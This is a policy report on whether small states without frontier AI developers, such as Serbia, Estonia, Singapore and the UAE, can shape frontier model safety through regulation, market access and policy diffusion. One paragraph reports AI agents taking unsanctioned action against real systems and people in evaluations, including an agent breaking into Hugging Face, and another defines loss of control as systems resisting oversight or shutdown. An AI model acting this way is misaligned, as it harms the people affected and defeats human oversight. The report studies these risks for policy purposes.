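# What small states without frontier developers can add to AI safety regulation

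## What a state can regulate when frontier models are built elsewhere

AI safety regulation is the law and official guidance meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, and the frontier developers that train them. Nearly all of these developers are American or Chinese, so other governments have to deal with models whose makers work under another country's law. Small states have the least bargaining power, and a foreign developer may have no reason to pay attention to the laws they pass.

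The difficulty starts with training, in which a developer runs an enormous computation over text, images and other data to adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model performs well across many tasks. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book, a huge effort made once, and everyday use of the model to printing copies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argue that this matters for law because a model acquires its capabilities in training, every product built on it inherits them, and no single product reveals them all. Their example is sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and if it can, people may produce it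 wherever the model is available.

Few places can train frontier models. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. According to the OECD essay, American firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, while China had 15% and Europe 5%.

### Models, products and who answers for them

Legislators rarely use the term "frontier model." The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses the wider term "general-purpose AI model." *Article 3* of the Act defines this as a model that shows significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, and many general-purpose models fall well short of it.

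Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so lawmakers use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. They count floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10^26.

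The other important distinction is between the model and the applications built on it. Suppose a clinic in Novi Sad, Serbia, books appointments through an assistant that a Belgrade firm built on an American model. Under the Act, the American company is the provider of the model because it developed the model and placed it on the market. The Belgrade firm is the provider of the system built on top, and the clinic is the deployer because it uses that system under its own authority. Serbia's parliament can bind the firm and the clinic, since both have premises, bank accounts and directors in the country. It can require the clinic to keep a human in charge of urgent cases and the firm to test the assistant in Serbian. Such rules can prevent real harm to patients, but they don't change the American model.

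Most AI rules outside the two leading countries apply at that application layer, and most are not binding. Schwab and colleagues reviewed provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the AI instruments of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were binding (hard law) rather than guidance, codes or strategies (soft law). Prohibitions covered what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and a prohibition on use can be enforced only after someone misuses the system. Outside the EU, the researchers found no jurisdiction in the sample that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The study left out defence and national security, and it counted a major article of a statute the same as a minor reporting rule, so it is good evidence of where duties fall but weak evidence of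 how much they achieve.

### What "frontier risk" usually means

Two dangers dominate the discussion. The first, which specialists call CBRN uplift, is that a model significantly increases the ability of a state, group or person to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is loss of control, which Schwab and colleagues define as covering systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down, that resist or get around human oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves.

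There is now some public evidence on the second. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, published an account of nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in the same month an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These cases involve agents doing damage that no one had authorised, but they are well short of a system nobody can switch off. There has been no comparable public incident involving biological weapons. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI told Soares that regulators should not ignore such risks merely because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

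Both dangers cross borders easily. If someone on another continent uses a model to make a pathogen, neither responsible use of the same model in Estonian clinics nor a total ban on it inside Estonia would protect Estonia. To lower the risk, somebody has to change how the developer trains, tests, secures or releases the model.

### The rules that already bind developers

The EU has the most developed law at this layer. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, expressly including risks from the model's development. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible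 corrective measures. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises providers and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes CBRN incidents and loss of control among the risks that providers must address.

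Officials have considerable powers on paper. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), they can demand access to a model's weights and to anything the provider's own employees can see. In urgent cases they can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, X accepted only its safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed when Soares wrote in July 2026.

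In the same month the EU amended the Act through the so-called Digital Omnibus, and news of "delays" has caused some confusion about what survived. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, for the most part to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. Those are application-layer rules. The regulation leaves the systemic-risk duties of Article 55 untouched, and the National Law Review likewise lists them among the requirements that keep their original timetable. Three smaller changes do bear on model developers:

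- The Commission now publishes its own assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, and can no longer give the code general validity through an implementing act.
- The AI Office, which already had sole charge of the model rules, becomes the sole supervisor of most products that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot. National authorities keep some exceptions, including law enforcement and products under EU safety legislation.
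- Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate sexual imagery of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for the purpose, and also those whose design or training makes such output foreseeable and reproducible if the provider has not built in adequate safeguards.

The last of these is a rare prohibition that covers how the provider made the system as well as what a user did with it.

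California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and in November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. The developers a small state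 would like to influence are therefore already subject to California law, as well as EU law.

### Small states, middle powers and the four cases

Research on this subject mostly concerns "middle powers". Schwab and colleagues use the term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still have influence as markets, as regional rule-makers or in international negotiations. Their sample includes Germany, Japan, India and the United Kingdom. In this report, a small state also hosts no frontier developer, and its market is too small to influence one on its own. The categories overlap, since Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are in the middle-power sample and are small states by this definition.

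If Germany or Japan cannot change a developer's conduct through market size, Serbia almost certainly cannot, but their success would not show that Serbia could do the same. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose position Schwab and colleagues summarise, argues that even the larger states' domestic rules were always a marginal constraint on frontier development and are now counterproductive. He thinks these states would do better to govern how models are deployed. That may be sound advice for a health ministry, but it would leave most of the risk from CBRN uplift or loss of control unaddressed, for the reason the Estonian clinics illustrate.

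Four countries serve as test cases.

- Serbia is an EU candidate state, which has to bring its law into line with the EU's before it has any vote on that law.
- Estonia is an EU member, so the AI Act applies there directly and Estonian ministers vote on changes to it.
- Singapore is an independent hub that hosts large American and Chinese technology firms side by side and has made a speciality of AI testing and diplomacy.
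- The United Arab Emirates hosts computing power for AI companies and invests in developers.

Some of the literature on such countries is more hopeful. In *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Pong Soon Wu argues that a small state gains bargaining power by making itself hard to do without as a site for data centres, cables, capital or talent. He points to Singapore's more than 70 data centres and to commitments there of over $850 million from Google and about $9.4 billion from Amazon Web Services. These figures show that companies want to be in Singapore, but Wu gives no example of a developer changing a model, a test or a release date at Singapore's request. He writes mainly about autonomy and influence, which a state can gain without making any model safer.

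### Do Emirati models make the UAE a frontier state?

The UAE belongs among the four only if none of its own developers is at the frontier, and unlike Serbia or Estonia it has spent heavily on training large models. Schwab and colleagues apply a workable test. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, according to published third-party estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. The UAE meets this test and is in their sample. France and Canada are closer to the boundary because of Mistral AI and Cohere, but both companies are also below the threshold.

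A rough calculation for one well-known Emirati model gives a sense of the distance. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, with 180 billion parameters (another word for weights) and 3.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

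Falcon 180B's training compute is about a twenty-sixth of California's threshold and also below the EU's. But the model is now old and later Emirati models may have used more, so the July 2026 cut-off matters more than this calculation.

Some doubt remains because outsiders' estimates of training computation can be wrong, and computation is an imperfect guide to capability. A developer can get more out of the same amount of computation by using better methods or by training on a stronger model's outputs. A fixed threshold also becomes less informative over time. Once the leading developers are far past 10^26 operations, a company that crosses that threshold will count as a frontier developer under Californian law even if it is well behind them. On present evidence, the UAE has no frontier developer. Owning shares in an American company does not change that, because the test is where the developer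 has its headquarters. Any influence the UAE has over frontier models has to come through its unusual assets, which are its sites, electricity and money.

### Three tests for a small state's measure

Governments describe almost any AI law or institute as a contribution to safety. Three tests help to judge whether one lowers frontier risk, and it must pass all three.

One criterion for a state's measure is whether it influences the developer. A legal duty is the obvious way to do this, but a purchasing condition, a vote in Brussels or a test result that the developer acts on would also count. The rules for the Novi Sad clinic may be useful to patients, but they don't meet this criterion.

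A measure should be judged by whether it has an effect beyond what developers already do because of other states' rules or their own policies. If Serbia enacted Article 55 of the EU AI Act word for word and every developer complied, a company that already evaluates its models for the AI Office would do nothing new, and risk would not change. Even California faced a version of this problem. In the findings of SB 53, in AGORA's text, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and justified the law on the ground that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A duplicate rule might still matter later if the EU weakened the original, but I would treat that as a possibility to be argued for in each case, not as a current effect.

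A small state may struggle to enforce its rules on frontier models. Soares notes that during the first year of the EU's model rules, the duties were in force but the Commission could neither investigate nor issue fines. Most testing bodies elsewhere are weaker still. Almost all of those that Schwab and colleagues examined lack the power to act on what they find. A small state must also hire people who can test a frontier model, though its workforce may include only a few dozen of them, and then persuade a foreign company to give them access.

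## Market access: when a developer would comply and when it would leave

A state that cannot regulate a developer's laboratory can still set conditions for selling in its territory. Governments do this with cars, medicines and toys, and exporters either change the product or give up the market. For frontier models, the idea is that Serbia, for example, would let an American developer sell there only if it met some safety condition, and the developer would make its model safer because it wants the revenue.

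For this to reduce frontier risk, four things have to be true:

1. Serbia can close its market to the developer, and would really do it.
2. Access is worth more to the developer than compliance costs.
3. Compliance changes the model as well as the paperwork.
4. The developer's home government does not retaliate hard enough to make Serbia back down.

### Closing the market

A government can shut out an online service by ordering the company to stop serving local users, telling internet providers to block it, or forbidding local firms to buy from it. Some users will get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Paying customers, especially companies with contracts, are much easier to cut off. The threat of exclusion has little force against developers of open-weight models, because they publish the weights for anyone to download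 and no longer control a copy once it is on a local server.

Italy showed in 2023 that a single country's regulator can get a developer to change its service. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, a form for people to object to their data being used in training, and an age check.

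That was quick, but it is a weak precedent for Serbia. Italy has almost sixty million people, and its order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that regulators across the EU enforce. The changes were also cheap, and none required a different model.

A threat to close the market also has to be believable, and it is less so when closure would hurt the state making the threat. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from a Spanish research foundation, describes an EU that depends far more on American digital services than the United States does on European providers. Serbia is in an even weaker position. If it shut out the American developer, the clinic in Novi Sad would lose its booking assistant and the Belgrade firm would lose its product. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that middle powers keep enough capacity to choose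 between American and Chinese suppliers. A second supplier would make the threat more believable, although switching to it would not make either model safer.

Many governments now worry more about losing access to frontier models than about how to restrict it. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice and research organisation, Anton Leicht called this access the most important thing a middle power needs. He suggested that states host data centres in return for guaranteed access. A government seeking such a guarantee will find it hard to threaten to refuse the same models. The US government can also cut off access for its own reasons. Leicht said that US export controls had left Anthropic's Fable model unavailable in every market at the time, including the United States.

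Since a ban at home does nothing about misuse abroad, it is useful against frontier risk only as a threat.

### What the Serbian market is worth

The following assumptions give a sense of scale. They are not estimates of any company's accounts.

- Serbia has 6.6 million people, and 3% of them pay $240 a year.
- Half of that revenue is left after the cost of computing and customer support.
- The developer releases four major models a year. Serbian law requires a separate evaluation of each, which costs $3 million including staff and legal work.
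- Each evaluation takes three months, so Serbian customers are always about one model behind, and a fifth of them cancel.

The revenue is then:

6,600,000 × 0.03 × $240 ≈ $48 million a year

About $24 million of this is left after running costs. The evaluations cost $12 million and the cancellations nearly $5 million, so the developer still makes about $7 million and has a reason to stay. If each evaluation costs $5 million instead, the developer loses about $1 million a year by staying. It breaks even at a little under $4.8 million per evaluation.

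Small changes in the assumptions therefore decide whether the developer complies or leaves. Sales to businesses would make Serbia more valuable to the developer. But if twenty countries of Serbia's size copied the rule, the developer would face eighty evaluations a year, so it might refuse to comply in Serbia mainly to discourage the others.

Serbia has much less leverage if its rule also affects customers elsewhere. Suppose the developer earns $30 billion a year worldwide, about 0.16% of it from Serbia. If a safety change reduced the developer's revenue in other countries by more than it earns in Serbia, complying would cost it more than leaving. The other three test cases have little more leverage, even if we assume that more people pay.

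| Market | People (approx.) | Revenue if 3% pay $240 | Revenue if 10% pay $240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.4 million | $10 million | $34 million |
| Singapore | 6.1 million | $44 million | $146 million |
| Serbia | 6.6 million | $48 million | $158 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 million | $79 million | $264 million |
| European Union | 450 million | $3.2 billion | $10.8 billion |

Even in the right-hand column, each of the four small states accounts for less than 1% of the developer's assumed revenue. Estonia's row matters least in practice, since Estonia is part of the EU market, where EU rules already apply.

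Companies have held products back from markets much larger than any small state's. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Irish regulators asked for more information on privacy. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing competition law, and the features reached European iPhones the following spring. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable.

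In these disputes, a market nearly seventy times the size of Serbia's could not always secure a product on the day of its release. The disputes concerned privacy, competition and general legal uncertainty, so they do not show how a developer would respond to a duty to reduce catastrophic risk. The London law firm Slaughter and May expects, in its September 2026 briefing *The EU AI Act*, that the Act could lead some providers to delay or withhold features or whole products in Europe.

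A developer can also stay in the market and dispute the rule. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice but did not leave Europe. According to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*, another law firm's briefing, the company objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and its head of global affairs called it overreach. The code is voluntary, so refusing to sign broke no law, but a company can also stay in the market while it challenges a binding rule in court. The AI Office may have the lawyers for such a case, but a Serbian regulator with a few specialists probably does not.

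### Whether compliance reaches the model

Even if the developer decides that Serbia is worth the effort, it may be able to comply without making its model any safer. People disagree about how often that would happen.

Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, took the sceptical side in his April 2026 essay *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*. As Schwab and colleagues report his argument, companies rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the GDPR and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, the expensive part is the trained model, which can stay the same in every market while the risk assessments and disclosures around it differ. A provider can therefore give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, at little extra cost.

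M. V. Iradukunda reached a different conclusion about the EU's code in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (2025). According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the code would apply its safety measures worldwide, because the measures all operate on the model and customising a model for each market is expensive.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a duty to mitigate risk may eventually require changes to the model itself, if the EU specifies its requirements early enough. The two positions therefore differ mostly on whether the code already does this.

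Suppose testers find that a model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The developer could retrain the model to refuse, which would give every customer who uses those weights the safer version. It could add a filter that blocks such requests, and switch it on only in some countries. Or it could record the finding, judge the risk acceptable and release the model unchanged. Iradukunda is right about retraining, but filtering and recording the finding fit Christoph's account.

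The EU's Code of Practice makes it harder for companies to record a danger and do nothing about it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable, then assess and mitigate risks to keep their models below those levels. But each company proposes its own levels, and a company that sets them high may not have to change anything.

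The cost of computing supports Iradukunda's argument. Lawyers at Slaughter and May write that running a different model for each region often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power. A company that has to change a model's weights will therefore usually change them everywhere or withhold the model from the region that requires the change.

There is one recent example of a worldwide change, though it does not concern weapons or loss of control. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form. Anthropic announced a technique that embeds a signal in text, apparently by slightly influencing which words the model chooses, and Slaughter and May cite the company as an example of a developer making global changes to comply with EU rules. Many users were angry that a legal requirement could affect the text they received. The case shows that a rule in one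 market can change what a model produces for people elsewhere. However, the rule came from the EU rather than a small state, and it did not require the company to make the model less capable of anything dangerous.

A change that applies only within a small state's borders is of little use to that state. A filter that works only in Serbia would satisfy a Serbian statute but leave the virus instructions available in every other country. To lower the risk, Serbia would have to ask for a worldwide change, and keeping 0.16% of its revenue gives a developer little incentive to make one.

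### Copied rules and new rules

Serbia could keep the developer's costs down by copying the EU's rules. The developer could then send Serbia the documents it already prepares for the AI Office and perhaps appoint a local representative. It would have almost no reason to leave, but it would not change the model, as with a word-for-word copy of Article 55.

Even the EU's own code may have added less to existing practice than its length suggests. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from Oxford, compared the individual safety measures in the code's third draft with passages from company documents showing what more than a dozen AI companies had already committed to or said they did. A published commitment doesn't prove what a company does, and a legal duty can stop the company from quietly dropping the commitment later. But the EU already provides that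 protection, and a Serbian copy would add little to it.

A new rule has a better chance of changing something. Serbia might require its own tests before release, or demand a lower level of risk than the EU accepts. But each difference from the EU's rules raises the developer's costs and gives it more reason to leave. South Korea, whose market is much larger than Serbia's, wrote a narrower rule than the EU's. According to Schwab and colleagues, its law covers only models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, that also meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. A developer that serves the EU and South Korea already has to work out two definitions, and Serbia's would add a third.

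If a small state copies rules that a developer already follows elsewhere, complying costs the developer little, but the rules also achieve little because the work is already done. Requiring new work could achieve more, but it may cost the developer more than the state's market is worth.

A developer is more likely to comply with new demands if they are easy to meet. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that Europe's influence depends on making its evaluations and documents easy to reuse. He proposes a standard summary for each evaluation that identifies the model version, the access testers had, the methods they used to draw out the model's capabilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without ordering another. He warns that without a common format, a company could end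 up preparing five different packages.

Serbia could require a copy of such a summary at almost no cost. This would give its officials useful information about the models that Serbian hospitals and ministries use, but the developer might not do anything differently.

The dilemma is also not inevitable, because a rule that costs the developer little can still improve safety. Suppose a model reliably refuses to help with a pathogen in English but not in Serbian. A requirement to test dangerous requests in Serbian might cost far less than a full evaluation. If the developer fixed the problem by retraining, the fix would be in the weights that everyone uses. Such a rule could pass all three tests from the previous section if nobody had already required Serbian testing and the developer would not have done it anyway. But Serbia would first have to find the gap, and a developer that learned of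 it might well fix it without a law.

### Pressure from Washington

American developers can ask their own government for help. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. The episode suggests how much a state far larger than Serbia will give up to keep its access to the American market, although the dispute was about tax rather than AI safety.

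The EU's AI rules also came under pressure. In April 2025, while the code was still in draft, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to it. The Commission had planned to finish the code by May but published it in July. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. In December 2025, the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other Europeans over what it called censorship of American platforms.

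Retaliation can extend beyond technology policy. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain in December 2025. A small state that starts a dispute over AI could end up making concessions on farming.

This pressure has had mixed results. The EU published the code, and its enforcement powers over model developers took effect on schedule in August 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Caroli and Uuk describe a July 2025 letter in which 46 European chief executives also asked for a delay. *The Washington Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that the new Commission had taken office committed to competitiveness and simpler regulation. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the United States.

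There is even less evidence about small states. None in Schwab and colleagues' sample has imposed an evaluation duty on developers, so the US government has had little occasion to punish one for it. Serbia might escape attention because it is small, but it would have much less to offer in a trade dispute than Canada or the EU. A developer may not bother to involve its government over a rule that costs it $12 million a year, since it can simply leave the market.

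### Leicht's case against using market leverage

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) is the most thorough critique of the approach. He wrote it for AI safety advocates, many of whom hoped to influence American developers through laws passed elsewhere. Leicht rejects the defence that such laws only regulate market entry, arguing that this makes no practical difference if a company has to change how it develops models to enter a market it needs.

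Leicht mainly argues that regulators can no longer rely on a consumer market to influence foreign companies as they once did. He says such rules work best the first time, when mid-level officials negotiate them with little public attention and companies build compliance systems that are hard to undo. The GDPR benefited from these conditions. AI is now a matter of high politics, and the US government watches closely who regulates its technology companies. If a European requirement becomes a serious burden, Leicht expects developers to seek the US government's help and use their own economic weight to avoid it.

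Leicht also doubts that the gains justified the effort. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code is a very effective tool for implementing the Act, but he is unsure how much the transparency it secured adds to California's SB 53.

Leicht also argues that the strategy does harm. American opponents of AI safety rules can call them European imports. Advocates have openly described foreign laws and treaties as ways to constrain America, and in Leicht's view this has hardened American opposition to all international agreements. At home, the same advocates lose influence over national AI policy by asking their governments to use scarce bargaining power for a global benefit. He recommends that they work instead on defences against misuse, the economic damage AI may do to countries without developers, and international stability.

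Leicht pointed to the repeated delays in the AI Act, but its rules for AI models kept their timetable. The EU's evaluation and mitigation duties also go further on paper than those in SB 53. His prediction about what happens when a rule becomes truly burdensome is still untested. EU law's advantage over Californian law does not help Serbia's case much, because a Serbian rule would have to improve on both.

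Schwab and colleagues respond to his critique by saying that the published record cannot yet settle the sceptical case, and that most of the states they studied have already made the change he recommends, since nearly all their rules concern how people use AI. If so, it is hard to blame development-focused laws in small states for much of the harm he describes, because hardly any such laws exist. The harm, if it is real, comes from the EU's rules and the advocates' campaigns.

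Anthonio Oladimeji, writing from Nigeria on an online forum, argues that policymakers need not choose between national interest and global safety. He says a Nigerian policymaker who understands how AI can be misused will protect Nigerians better and have more to contribute to international negotiations. This is a reasonable answer to Leicht's claim about lost credibility and a case for education and expertise, but it gives no reason to think that a developer would change a model to keep selling in Nigeria.

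A 2026 essay from the research group Forethought is more optimistic about leverage. It proposes that middle powers keep as much economic and military weight as they can while AI advances, starting with equal commercial access to American models. They would later use that weight to ensure that a superintelligent system refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This proposal is more ambitious than anything in the EU's code because it would set a condition on how a developer builds its model. It depends on states having something the developer or its government cannot easily do without. Under the assumptions above, a developer could easily do without $24 million a year from Serbia.

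## How AI laws spread from one state to another

A developer has little reason to change a model for a rule that applies only in Serbia, but might change it if forty countries had the same rule. One defence of AI laws in small states is therefore that they help good rules spread. Whether they do depends on why governments copy one another and which parts of a law they copy.

Political scientists call the spread of policies from one state to another policy diffusion, or regulatory diffusion when the policy is a rule. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, say that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. They contrast this with the simpler assumption that each government decides on its own. For example, two parliaments alarmed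 by the same deepfakes may independently pass similar laws. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is the outcome of states' policies becoming more alike. A list of countries with similar AI laws is therefore evidence of convergence, but it does not show that one country's law influenced another's.

### Why governments copy one another

The literature describes four mechanisms: pressure, competition, learning and imitation.

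Laws can spread through pressure, which Simmons and colleagues call coercion. A weaker state adopts a policy because a stronger state or an international organisation has changed what it stands to gain or lose. The means range from military threats to conditions on loans. The clearest example in AI is EU accession, which is a large part of why Serbia has a draft AI law. This is a mild form of coercion, since Serbia applied to join. Most theories of coercion assume that the weaker state would rather resist, but this is hard to establish because governments sometimes welcome outside conditions that help them pass policies they already wanted.

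Competition affects lawmaking when businesses or customers can go elsewhere. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town. Governments that fear losing AI investment have a similar reason to keep their rules light. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect Canada to pass a general AI law, and attributed this to the government prioritising commercialisation. That fits an explanation based on competition, although the researchers do not report that the expert named a rival country Canada was watching.

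A state can learn from another's policy only if there is evidence that the policy worked. Few AI laws are old enough to provide any, so the best candidate for an example of learning is the AI safety institute. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of these institutes that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain. Governments that founded institutes later could see that British testers had obtained access to frontier models, though they may also have wanted an institute simply because Britain had one.

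Imitation is when a government copies another because of who that other government is, without waiting for results. Chile's AI bill looks like an example. Schwab and colleagues consulted two Chilean experts, one of whom described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the EU AI Act. The bill has been before the legislature since 2024, when nobody could yet know how well the Act would work. Neither expert expected the bill to go further in its present form.

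The four mechanisms are hard to separate because all of them can make neighbouring governments adopt similar rules. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found a way to do it for smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They looked for a different sign of each:

- for learning, whether a city was more likely to act once many others in its state had done so;
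- for competition, whether nearby cities stood to take its business;
- for imitation, whether its nearest larger neighbour had acted;
- for coercion, whether state law already covered the matter or forbade local rules.

"The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion," a 2008 study of antismoking policies in U.S. cities, found evidence that policies spread through learning, economic competition, imitation, and coercion. The effect of imitation faded soonest. Smaller cities learned less from others, imitated more, and were more exposed to competition and coercion.

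The finding about size plausibly applies to national ministries too, although US states have powers to overrule their cities that the EU does not have over Serbia. A government with three officials working on AI cannot study a foreign law as closely as one with three hundred. Even larger governments may not study foreign laws very closely. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reviewed research on economic liberalisation and found strong support for competition and imitation as explanations for its spread, but thought that fully rational learning demanded too much information. A small state that adopts a foreign AI law is therefore likely to do so before anyone knows whether the law reduces risk.

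### The two Brussels effects

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies her work to the draft AI Act and distinguishes two versions of the effect. In the de facto effect, companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, although no law there requires it. In the de jure effect, other states adopt laws influenced by the EU's.

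The de facto effect occurs when a company decides to stay in the EU market and then chooses to sell one compliant product everywhere rather than separate versions. A company is more likely to stay if the market is large, or if customers keep buying when a rule raises the price or removes a feature. Whether it sells a single product depends mostly on how early in development the two versions would have to diverge.

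Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure effect. A government may use the EU law as a blueprint. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies, such as those that write technical standards. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rule elsewhere, so that local competitors bear the cost too. The EU may also reward states that have equivalent laws. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear reported case of an EU rule spreading through lobbying, an environmental management scheme that became an international standard in 1996.

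How much a small state gains by copying an EU rule depends on how developers respond to the original. If a developer retrains the model it sells everywhere, people in Serbia get the safer model whether or not Serbia has an AI law, so a strong de facto effect makes the copy redundant. If the developer only adds a filter for EU customers, a Serbian copy of the rule could get the filter switched on in Serbia but nowhere else, which protects very little against a danger that crosses borders.

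### How far the GDPR comparison goes

People who expect the AI Act to spread usually point to the GDPR. Privacy laws have indeed spread. By March 2025, 172 countries had them, starting with Sweden in 1973 (Greenleaf 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). An average of 3.3 new countries a year adopted one over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020. A more recent count by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found data protection frameworks in 179 of the 240 jurisdictions examined, covering about 80% of the world's people (Simpson, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*).

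Many of these laws are older than the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, so neither figure shows how many countries copied it. An earlier study by Greenleaf, which Siegmann and Anderljung describe, comes closer to measuring influence. In 2012 he examined 33 of the 39 national privacy laws outside Europe, looking for ten features that the EU's 1995 data protection directive had added to those in earlier international agreements. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of the ten features, and thirteen had at least nine. Countries are unlikely to have come up with so many of the same features independently.

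All four test cases have data protection laws of this kind. The GDPR applies directly in Estonia. CEPA's country-by-country survey includes Serbia's law. According to the survey, the UAE's 2021 law was heavily inspired by the GDPR, and Singapore's 2012 law, as amended, clearly drew on it but remained friendlier to business. Several other adopters, including Egypt and Indonesia, had no working regulator, according to the same survey.

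AI laws differ from the GDPR in several ways, most obviously in what a state gains by copying them. Under the GDPR, the European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately, and personal data can then flow there from the EU without further safeguards. Japan strengthened its law and received such a decision. The draft AI Act had no adequacy rule, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out. Copying the Act doesn't make it easier for a country's companies to sell an AI product to, say, an Estonian hospital.

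The GDPR also has a wider reach than the AI Act, since it can cover a company anywhere that handles the data of people in the EU, while the AI Act mainly concerns companies whose products come onto the EU market. The GDPR gave companies the reason Christoph described to run one data system everywhere, though some still treated regions differently. For example, when WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in January 2021, some of the most criticised parts applied only outside Europe.

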